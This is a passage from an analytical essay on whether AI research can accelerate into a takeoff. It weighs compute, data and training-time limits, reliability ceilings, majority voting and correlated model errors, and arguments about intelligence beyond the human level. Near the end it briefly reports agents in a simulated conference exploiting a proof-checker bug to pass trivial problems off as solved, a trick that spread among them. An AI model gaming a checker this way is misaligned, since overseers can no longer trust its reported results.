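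Newman accepted that his argument from Amdahl's law had relied mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He still thought the forecast might underestimate how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, or overestimate how much a superhuman coder speeds up research. So Amdahl's law is a good reason to expect partial automation to have limited effects. If the last few tasks are hard to automate, they could delay a takeoff for years, but the law doesn't limit what happens once AI can do all the tasks.

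Greenblatt agreed that compute could still be a serious bottleneck. He guessed that the best employees at an AI company use compute ten times as well as the median employee. An AI two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee would use compute 100 times as well as that employee. This extrapolates far outside the human range. Even a hundredfold gain is a little under seven doublings, so it would postpone a compute bottleneck without removing it. Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff than *AI 2027* predicted.

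### More kinds of task, or the same tasks more cheaply

AI can speed up research by taking on new kinds of tasks or by doing its existing tasks with less compute. Tadepalli (2026) models the two separately in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The standard equation combines the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

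In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the research, but the same number of AI workers are spread over more tasks. A fixed workforce can't keep progress accelerating while ideas get harder to find.

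Each kind of progress has a return, comparable to r, that must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. (Both rates are continuously compounded, so efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year.)

Tadepalli calculates the return for capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Using the distribution of METR's task lengths, he finds that each time the horizon doubles, models take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return is 3.45 when he counts only the horizon growth that comes from better software.

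That figure assumes that more of one kind of research work can partly make up for a shortage of another. With unlimited AI labour and 10% of the work left to people, research could go 366 times as fast under Tadepalli's central value, compared with ten times under Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the return falls from 3.45 to 1.35, which is still enough. It falls to about 0.5 if long tasks also make up as much of research as the low end of Tadepalli's range implies.

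Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Researchers also most need to measure the rate of efficiency progress, because knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

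The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and GPT-5 consistently failed a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so he counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency. Making AI more reliable at work it can already do, say from 99% to 99.9%, is therefore the kind of progress that is scarce in this model.

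### Training time

However quickly AI researchers think, they can't use a new model until someone has trained it. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If each run took three months, a company could complete at most eight in a row in two years, even with no testing between them. That might be enough for a takeoff. If each generation were four times as efficient as the last, eight generations would multiply efficiency by about 65,000. If each were only 1.5 times as efficient, they would multiply it by about 26.

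Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly with further training or better tools, so not every improvement requires training a new model from scratch. More efficient code for running a model immediately increases the number of AI researchers, with no training.

Better algorithms can also shorten training runs. After two doublings of training efficiency, a three-month run takes about three weeks on the same hardware, but it produces a model no more capable than the three-month run did. A company therefore has to divide each efficiency gain between faster runs and more capable models.

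Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much the time needed to train models slows progress, and they say it is unclear how much the workarounds can help. But a minimum length for training runs rules out the most extreme scenarios, in which AI goes through many generations in a few days, unless most of the improvement comes without retraining.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Expert demonstrations may also run short, because people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

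Reinforcement learning already helps in maths and coding, because a program can check a model's attempts. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Progress may be slower in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower or noisier.

Some parts of AI development also lack a reliable score. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. He doubts that AI supervision could catch such changes. He also says his Tülu 3 team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the models' maths and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

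How much a data shortage would slow the loop depends on what has driven algorithmic progress so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of this progress is really progress in data. Some improvements in data, such as filtering bad text out of the training set, give a one-off gain. AI might be able to produce other kinds of data in bulk, including practice problems with automatic scoring. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

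A data shortage could also lead to a lopsided acceleration. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI algorithms, which are relatively easy to practise and score. AI could keep getting better at them while its other abilities improved much more slowly. AI research would then accelerate without producing AI that was far superhuman in general, unless the narrow system discovered a way of learning that needed much less data. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spillovers possible.

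### Short bursts

AI will probably help much more with some parts of training a model than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show why this could lead to a temporary spurt of growth, even if progress is self-sustaining at first.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so training is 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved process took no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI improves the other process too.

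Some components are also close to a natural limit. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the speed the hardware allows, it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and could still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Impressive results on optimisation tasks are therefore a poor guide to how long the acceleration will last. Cunningham and Shetty compare optimisation to apple picking, in which a given AI quickly takes all the apples it can reach. In METR's tests on speeding up a small training run, agents quickly found all the improvements they could.

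Acceleration can continue after one burst ends, because a more capable model can get further than its predecessor. Over a longer period, successive bursts could even look like steady growth, but only if each one produces a model good enough to start the next.

### Lambert's case that friction wins

Lambert argues that frictions like these will prevent a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development and may soon meet a common definition of AGI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because more is lost to repetition and friction as companies add agents and compute. His view is close to the claim that AGI would bring better systems without faster progress, but he doesn't base it on a ceiling on reliability.

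The first of Lambert's three reasons is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. He says more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls the hype around AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs automatically, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, and says it never changed how he did his job.

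Lambert's second reason is that each added agent contributes less. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to assign them all work. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. In the standard equation, this means a low λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. With 100 times as many researchers, progress is ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.2.

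The third reason is that people decide who gets the computing power. Lambert doubts that companies will give AI billions of dollars' worth of it to run its own experiments from start to finish. He calls this a small friction, but one that better models won't remove.

He also relies on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Estimates of r already include this effect, since they measure how much more effort each improvement takes. The brake is a reason to expect a low r, but someone who accepts an r of 1.4 can't count it as an additional obstacle.

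#### The forecasts against 2026

In April 2025, Lambert predicted that AI would make "a ton of progress, but it will not be an obvious acceleration". That now looks wrong for Anthropic, since METR found that the company's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lambert also said AI research was very unlikely to go from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years, and nothing so far contradicts that.

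METR's result doesn't refute his point about narrow research either, because it applies to well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected agents to do well.

The evidence on large numbers of agents is also incomplete. Lambert wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026) that a few organisations were using thousands of agents at once, fairly productively. But OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday is an average of about three agents per person during working hours, which is within the range where Lambert expected large gains. The returns at 30 or 300 agents per person will be a better test of his argument.

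Companies have been more willing to give agents computing power than Lambert's third reason suggests. For example, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models has grown 100-fold, though it could still be small, and people still choose most of the projects.

Naam, another sceptic, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, which matches the lower of Cunningham and colleagues' two estimates and is well below the higher one, 0.59. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

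Lambert's forecast of linear progress could still be right. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and now stays constant, progress is linear, only steeper. A second doubling without a matching increase in staff and hardware would be much harder to reconcile with friction keeping progress linear. Lambert has also become less definite. In his introduction to a September 2026 podcast with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, he wrote that both of them were very uncertain about where AI is heading.

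## Whether reliability has a ceiling, and what raising it would do

Shortages of compute, data and training time limit how fast AI improves. A reliability ceiling would instead limit how good a system of a given intelligence can get, however long its developers work on it. Whether such a ceiling exists depends on where a system's errors come from.

No agent can eliminate errors when the outcome is random or the necessary information is missing. An agent predicting whether a radioactive atom will decay within its half-life will be right half the time, however intelligent it is. Greater intelligence can only remove errors that come from the agent's own limits. For example, if a coding agent breaks a program because it overlooked one of the 300 places that use a function, the information was in the code, and a better agent would have found it.

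Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks. One is impossible because the instructions leave out a fact that nobody can recover. Another 20 are too hard for this agent, however often it tries. It can do the other 979 but sometimes slips. Even if its developers eliminate every slip, its success rate can't exceed 97.9%. A more intelligent agent that can also do 19 of the 20 hard tasks has a ceiling of 99.8%, and no agent can go above 99.9%. This is the strongest form of the counterargument, and some evidence fits it. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, so more careful work alone would probably not have been enough to complete them.

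An agent can remove some of the error that looks irremovable, though, by asking a question or taking a measurement. An agent told to book "the usual hotel" can't know which of two hotels the customer means, but it can ask. More intelligent agents should be better at noticing that information is missing and finding it, so less of the error should be irremovable for them.

### A ceiling that researchers have measured

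Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured something close to such a ceiling. They trained language models on maths problems with checkable answers, mostly using a fairly small model, and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training. As compute C increased, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

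R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

Well past the midpoint, the gap between the pass rate R and its ceiling A shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), where C is compute. If B is 1, ten times the compute cuts the gap to a tenth, but no amount of compute raises the pass rate above A.

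The ceiling applies to a fixed model and training method, and engineering details can move it. When Khatri and colleagues did the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A better way of running several parts of the training at once hardly changed A, but let the model approach it with much less compute. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. A plateau is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of its intelligence, because a rounding problem could also produce one.

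### What many attempts can do

These pass rates are averages over single attempts, and a system can make more than one. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of three attempts is wrong only if at least two of them are. If η is the error rate of one attempt, the chance of that is

3η² − 2η³ = 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028

so the vote is right 97.2% of the time. A majority of five is right 99.1% of the time, and a majority of nine 99.9%. Nine attempts thus turn one nine into three. At 14 months per nine, METR's faster trend, developers would need more than two years to gain those two nines by improving the model.

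*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a general result, Condorcet's jury theorem, to committees of models. If the members' errors are independent and each member is right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% as the committee grows.

A machine that relies on votes still needs a part to count them, and that part can fail too. John von Neumann solved this problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), his work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In his model, each part independently gives a wrong output with probability ε. It seems that the whole machine can't be more reliable than this, because its answer comes from a single last part.

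Von Neumann's way round the limit was to send each signal along a bundle of many lines. For example, a bundle might count as "on" if at least 90% of its lines are on and "off" if at most 10% are. No single part then determines the answer. Errors still build up from one step to the next, so the machine has to clean up the signal after each step. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, explain that it can do this with parts that take three lines each and output the majority. If a share η of the lines is wrong before a round of this, the share afterwards is

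ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If parts fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle in which 10% of the lines are wrong will have 3.3% wrong after one round, 0.8% after two and 0.5% after three. The share of wrong lines can't fall below 0.5%, but that is far below the 10% at which the signal becomes unclear. If the parts are good enough to begin with, a designer can make the chance of a wrong reading as small as desired by adding lines.

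So a limit on how reliable one part can be need not limit the whole machine to the same level. Human organisations work on a similar principle. No pilot or mechanic makes as few as one mistake in a billion hours, yet aviation regulators can set that target for catastrophic errors because second pilots, inspections and backup systems catch most individual mistakes.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

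Von Neumann assumed independent failures to keep the analysis simple, but called dependent failures "a good deal more realistic". Dependent failures are also the best defence of the ceiling argument. The table shows the results for an agent with 90% accuracy if it fails every attempt at 2% of tasks and its errors on the rest are independent.

| Attempts | All errors independent | 2% of tasks defeat every attempt |
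|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | just under 98% |

Voting can't raise reliability above 98%, however many attempts the agent makes. Different models often fail on the same tasks, which limits how much using several of them would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, voting across models will help less as they improve.

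More recent tests found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and wrong answers shared by the two companies' models tended to be confident. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between companies' models as proof.

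One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent answers a group of n correlated answers is worth. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. By the formula, 30 answers are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and a million would be worth only 1.69. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this, since removing the suspect questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

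Correlated errors don't always limit how accurate voting can become. *Odds Law* proves that some error remains, however large the committee, only if shared circumstances can push its members' accuracy below 50%. If a confusing question lowers everyone's accuracy from 90% to 60%, adding members can still lead the committee to the right answer, but if accuracy falls to 40%, adding members makes a wrong answer more likely.

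*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the remaining error for a standard statistical model, in which each voter's mistakes depend partly on a difficulty that all of them share and partly on chance. If each voter has accuracy α and the correlation between voters is ρ, the error of an unlimited vote is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters with 90% accuracy, this gives:

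| Correlation ρ | Accuracy of an unlimited vote |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 96.5% |
| 0.78 | 92.7% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation among 67 models on a set of maths problems, and the last row uses the average. At that correlation, even a vote with unlimited voters adds less than three percentage points to a single model's accuracy.

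Chen also counted how often every model failed on the same question, since no method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed there. All the models failed on 5.2% of the maths problems (17 of 330), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. On difficult programming problems, for which Chen tested 18 models, all of them failed on 7.9% (5 of 63). Both rates depend on few cases, and the automatic grading may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

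Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because among dozens of models one will often guess correctly. When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. Research problems don't come with answer options, so the higher failure rate is probably the better guide to how models would do in research.

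These results also show that a committee works better when its members are different models of similar quality. Across all groups of three models from a pool of 15, Chen found that a majority vote did worse on average than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it. But among models of similar quality, combining three different ones beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. That is far less than the 7.2 points that a majority vote would add if three voters were each 90% accurate and made errors independently.

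### How checking adds nines

If someone can check the answers, the system needs only one correct attempt, not a majority. With a perfect checker, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts reaches 99.9% reliability with ten independent attempts. In the Colombian law test, perfect checking would have raised the 15 models' combined accuracy from 84.3% with voting to 98.4%, but no higher, because no model got the remaining 1.6% right.

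In mathematics, a proof checker is an almost perfect test. It verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes is reliable however often the AI failed before finding it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass all of them and still have a bug.

An imperfect check can still add nines of reliability. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a test passes every correct answer but only 1% of the wrong ones. The odds that an answer is correct are 9:1 before the test and 900:1 after it passes, or about 99.9%. A second test just as good would add another two nines if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but none if it passed the same wrong answers.

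Shared mistakes are also a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they had got wrong. So a model may be a poor checker of the first system that surpasses it.

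Organisations can also require more than a bare majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose thresholds for cases where accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, or the reverse. An AI company could require nearly unanimous approval before agents change a training run, and accept that this will block some good changes. That can reduce harmful mistakes, but it can't catch an error that all the agents make.

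The ceiling argument is weakest where quick, trustworthy tests exist, such as timing new code to see whether it runs faster. It is stronger for work such as choosing a research direction, where there is no quick test and similar models may share the same blind spots. Voting is also harder there, because ten agents can't take a majority of ten different research plans.

### Does a higher ceiling change the pace?

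The rest of the counterargument is that AGI would raise the ceiling without speeding up progress. Whether that is true depends on what determines the pace. Let n be the number of nines a system has and N its ceiling. Suppose n is two, N is three, and the system gains half a nine per year, and that AGI then raises N to five.

The claim holds if the pace is fixed. The system gains half a nine per year until it reaches its ceiling, then stops. The higher ceiling lets progress continue for six years instead of two, but no nine arrives sooner. The pace would be fixed if every nine took the same work, as Karpathy said, and the workforce never grew. The exception is a system already at its ceiling, which isn't improving and would start again if the ceiling were raised.

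The pace may instead depend on how much room is left below the ceiling. Improvements could be easy to find when a system is far from its limit and scarce when it is close:

pace = k × (N − n)

If k is 0.5 a year and n is 2, reliability rises by 0.5 × (3 − 2), or half a nine, per year under the old ceiling. Under the new one, it rises by 0.5 × (5 − 2), or one and a half nines, per year. Raising the ceiling triples the pace at once, but the pace then falls as reliability approaches the new ceiling. It stays high only if the ceiling keeps rising.

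The training curves that Khatri and colleagues measured behave similarly, although they track pass rates rather than nines. The gain at every level of compute is proportional to A − R0, the ceiling minus the starting pass rate. If training starts at a pass rate of 20%, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61% and changing nothing else makes the gain at every level of compute 28% larger.

Finally, the pace may depend on research labour, including AI labour. Reliability affects how much of this labour is available because people have to supervise agents that make mistakes. Say a researcher needs 5 minutes to check a finished task and an hour to redo a failed one. With a 90% reliable agent, an average task takes 11 minutes of the researcher's time. At 99% it takes 5.6 minutes, and at 99.9% just over 5, so going from 99% to 99.9% saves little time if the researcher still checks every task. But if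 the 99.9% agent is reliable enough that the researcher can check only one task in ten, the average falls to about half a minute, even if every failure eventually has to be redone. The researcher can then oversee about 20 times as much work as with the 90% agent.

In a simple version of this model, each added nine of reliability doubles the effective workforce, so each nine takes half as long as the last. The table shows how long the system takes in each case to get from two nines to higher levels, now that its ceiling is five nines.

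| What determines the pace | Three nines | Four nines | 4.9 nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pace | 24 months | 48 months | 70 months |
| Room left below the ceiling | 10 months | 26 months | 82 months |
| Research labour, doubling with each nine | 24 months | 36 months | 41 months |

The system whose pace depends on how much room for improvement is left improves fastest at first but finishes last. Only the growing workforce makes each additional nine of reliability arrive sooner than the one before. The old ceiling of three nines (99.9%) would have stopped this acceleration before it began, but the higher ceiling allows it.

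The workforce could also grow much more than this once AI no longer needs human supervision. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* suggests a quick rise from the few hundred people who do software research at leading companies to the equivalent of millions.

Anyone who says AGI would raise the ceiling without speeding progress therefore has to assume that the pace of progress doesn't depend on how far reliability is below the ceiling or on the supply of researchers. The second assumption is especially hard to defend, because AGI adds researchers unless it is too expensive to run. The claim could still be right if extra researchers achieve nothing, for instance because experimental compute limits progress, as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies. But then the shortage of compute would prevent a takeoff whether or not reliability had a ceiling.

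### Fast progress to a finite limit

A process can have a ceiling and still reach it quickly. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the feedback can't get louder than the amplifier's limit, but it reaches that limit almost immediately.

The usual formula for growth under a limit is the logistic curve:

dx/dt = g × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x could be an AI system's research output relative to its starting level, K the highest level it can reach, and g the growth rate it would have with no limit. Suppose output would double every three months without a limit, and the limit is 100 times the starting level. Output then grows tenfold in 10.4 months, compared with 10.0 months without a limit. It reaches half the limit, 50 times the starting level, after 20 months. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting level, output would reach half of it after 30 months. A high limit therefore makes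 little difference for most of the growth. If the limit were only twice the starting level, output could at most double, which is too little to count as a takeoff, however fast it happened.

Cunningham and colleagues note that if capabilities hit a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could still accelerate. The same AI would keep getting cheaper, so a company could run many more copies of it without making any copy better.

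A ceiling on reliability also doesn't imply a ceiling on intelligence, because reliability depends on which tasks we count. A system that solved one in ten of the hardest open problems in mathematics would be 10% reliable on them, yet well beyond any human mathematician. A proof checker could discard its failures, which would take little more than computing time. Low reliability is a much bigger problem in long projects, where one uncaught mistake can ruin the result.

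## Whether intelligence stops near the human level

Faster AI research can lead to a takeoff only if AI can become much more intelligent than the best people. Otherwise, research would soon run out of improvements, except for ways to make human-level AI cheaper.

"Human level" covers a wide range. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system about as capable as the median person at most intellectual tasks. That is a lower bar than doing nearly all intellectual work as well as the people who now do it. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The gap between the two bars is wide enough to include an extraordinary AI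 that matches the best specialist in every field but surpasses none of them.

### Where the step past human level could fail

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers split the route to superintelligence into two steps. He argued that the first, from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person, depends on whether people build the AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a child far cleverer than anyone before. A working copy of a brain in software might be just as hard to improve if nobody understood it, though it could run faster. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. They have done both for over a decade, so the first step fails only if the method stops working at about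 the level people happen to have reached.

The second step goes from slightly superhuman AI to AI as far above us as we are above mice. For this, a more intelligent system has to be correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers described three ways the step could fail:

- There may be little or no room above the human level.
- There may be room, but systems at our level may be unable to reach it.
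- Each gain may lead to a smaller one. If the first generation is 10% more intelligent than people, the next adds 5%, the one after that 2.5% and so on, then the total gain never gets above about 21%, however many generations there are.

Chalmers accepted that physics and computation set some limit on intelligence. But he saw little reason to think human brains are near it, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach it. People are already improving AI, so human-level AI would be unable to start the process only if it failed at work that humans manage. Diminishing gains are the most serious of the three objections, but they don't depend on anything special about the human level. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are attempts to measure them.

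### Learning from human work

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and a perfect imitation of a scientist is only as good as the scientist. On this view, AI improves quickly while it catches up with people, because it can copy answers they have already found, and slows down once there are none left to copy.

A model trained on human data can still surpass the people who produced it. If people make different mistakes, a model that learns their most common answers can be right more often than any of them, just as a majority vote can. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist can run an experiment and write down the result, but a model predicting that line of the report has to work out what the chemicals will do.

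Developers can also train AI on its own attempts. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from a large collection of human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. DeepMind later applied a similar method to mathematics with AlphaProof. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, DeepMind translated a million problems supplied by people into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then learned by trial and error, trying to find the proofs itself.

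This kind of training needs a reliable score, which gets harder to provide as AI becomes more capable than the people scoring it. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and even an automatic checker doesn't always solve it. They describe a simulated conference where a group of agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly, though other agents reported the cheating. Rewarding those agents for their scores would have trained them to exploit the bug.

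In a stronger version of the argument, Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, proposes that AI trained on human work may face an "abstraction barrier", able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues find it highly improbable that a modern language model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has suggested a similar test, in which an AI has to come up with the theory from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said in 2025 that AI clearly couldn't do this.

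The test with Newton seems unfair, because no single person of that time could have passed it either. The work took a whole civilisation more than two centuries of experiments, instruments and new mathematics. A fairer comparison would give many AI systems laboratories and let them build on each other's results. Hassabis's version is better, since one person did pass it. Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think it might limit only individual systems, and large groups of them could still go well past the human level.

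### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence doesn't reside in a brain alone. It also depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so improving the brain by itself achieves little. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded.)

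Chollet's most general claim was that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern to find, while the real world has plenty. In a world with patterns, some methods are clearly more general than others. He illustrated this with ways to predict a series of coin flips:

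- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for one particular coin.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. It can learn the bias of any coin.
- If the flips go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads and never notices the repetition. A person soon does.
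- Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the series and gives more weight to the shorter ones. With enough data it learns any pattern that a program can generate, including ones no person would spot. It is an ideal that no real computer can run in full.

People rank above Laplace's rule on this scale, but not at the top. This rebuts the claim that general intelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show how far above the human level a real machine could get.

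Chollet argued that intelligence depends heavily on culture, citing children who grew up in the wild and could no longer acquire language when they returned to society. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had no reason to build brains that can develop without other people, because almost every child grows up around them. The wild children show that a human brain needs some experience of other people, but not that every mind needs as much or that getting it has to take decades. AlphaGo Zero learned Go through three days of practice instead of drawing on centuries of human Go culture.

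Since then, Chollet has proved largely right about culture, as language models learned most of what they can do from the written record of civilisation. But relying on that record hasn't held them back in the way he expected. A person can absorb only a tiny part of it in a lifetime, while a model takes in much of it during training, and every copy starts with the same knowledge.

Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that people differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build on the combination. Any complex mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone,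 and even Einstein's brain was a variation on the same design. So we can't infer the limits of intelligence from what the cleverest people achieve, just as we can't conclude that humans can't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

Finally, Chollet pointed out that no individual can build a human-level AI because doing so takes a civilisation, so he expected no single AI to build one better than itself. But civilisation had also put centuries of effort into chess, and IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky asked what makes designing AI different from chess. One answer is that designing AI also requires chips, electricity and experiments. These needs are a good reason to expect bottlenecks, but bottlenecks limit how fast AI improves and have no particular connection with the human level.

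### Can people already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch gave a different argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. Given enough time and memory, a simple general-purpose computer can run any program that a more powerful one can. Deutsch argues that, in the same way, a mind that can create new explanations can eventually grasp any explanation, so nothing could exceed our capacity to understand as we exceed that of chimpanzees. An AI might think faster and remember more, but people can extend their own speed and memory with computers.

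There is a proof of universality for computers but no comparable one for human understanding. Even if Deutsch is right that human understanding is universal, that doesn't rule out a takeoff, because being able to understand something doesn't determine how long it takes. If a chess program examines a million positions a second, a person could follow the same program with a pencil, but at one position a minute they would need nearly two years, working day and night, to do one second of the program's work, and they would lose every game. Similarly, if an AI could work out in a week what would take a research field a decade, people's ability to understand the results eventually would hardly help anyone competing with it.

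If Deutsch is right, someone could follow any thought an AI had, given enough help. That would matter for whether people could check what AI was doing, but not much for how quickly AI could surpass them.

### What limits a brain and not a machine

The human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in a glass fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

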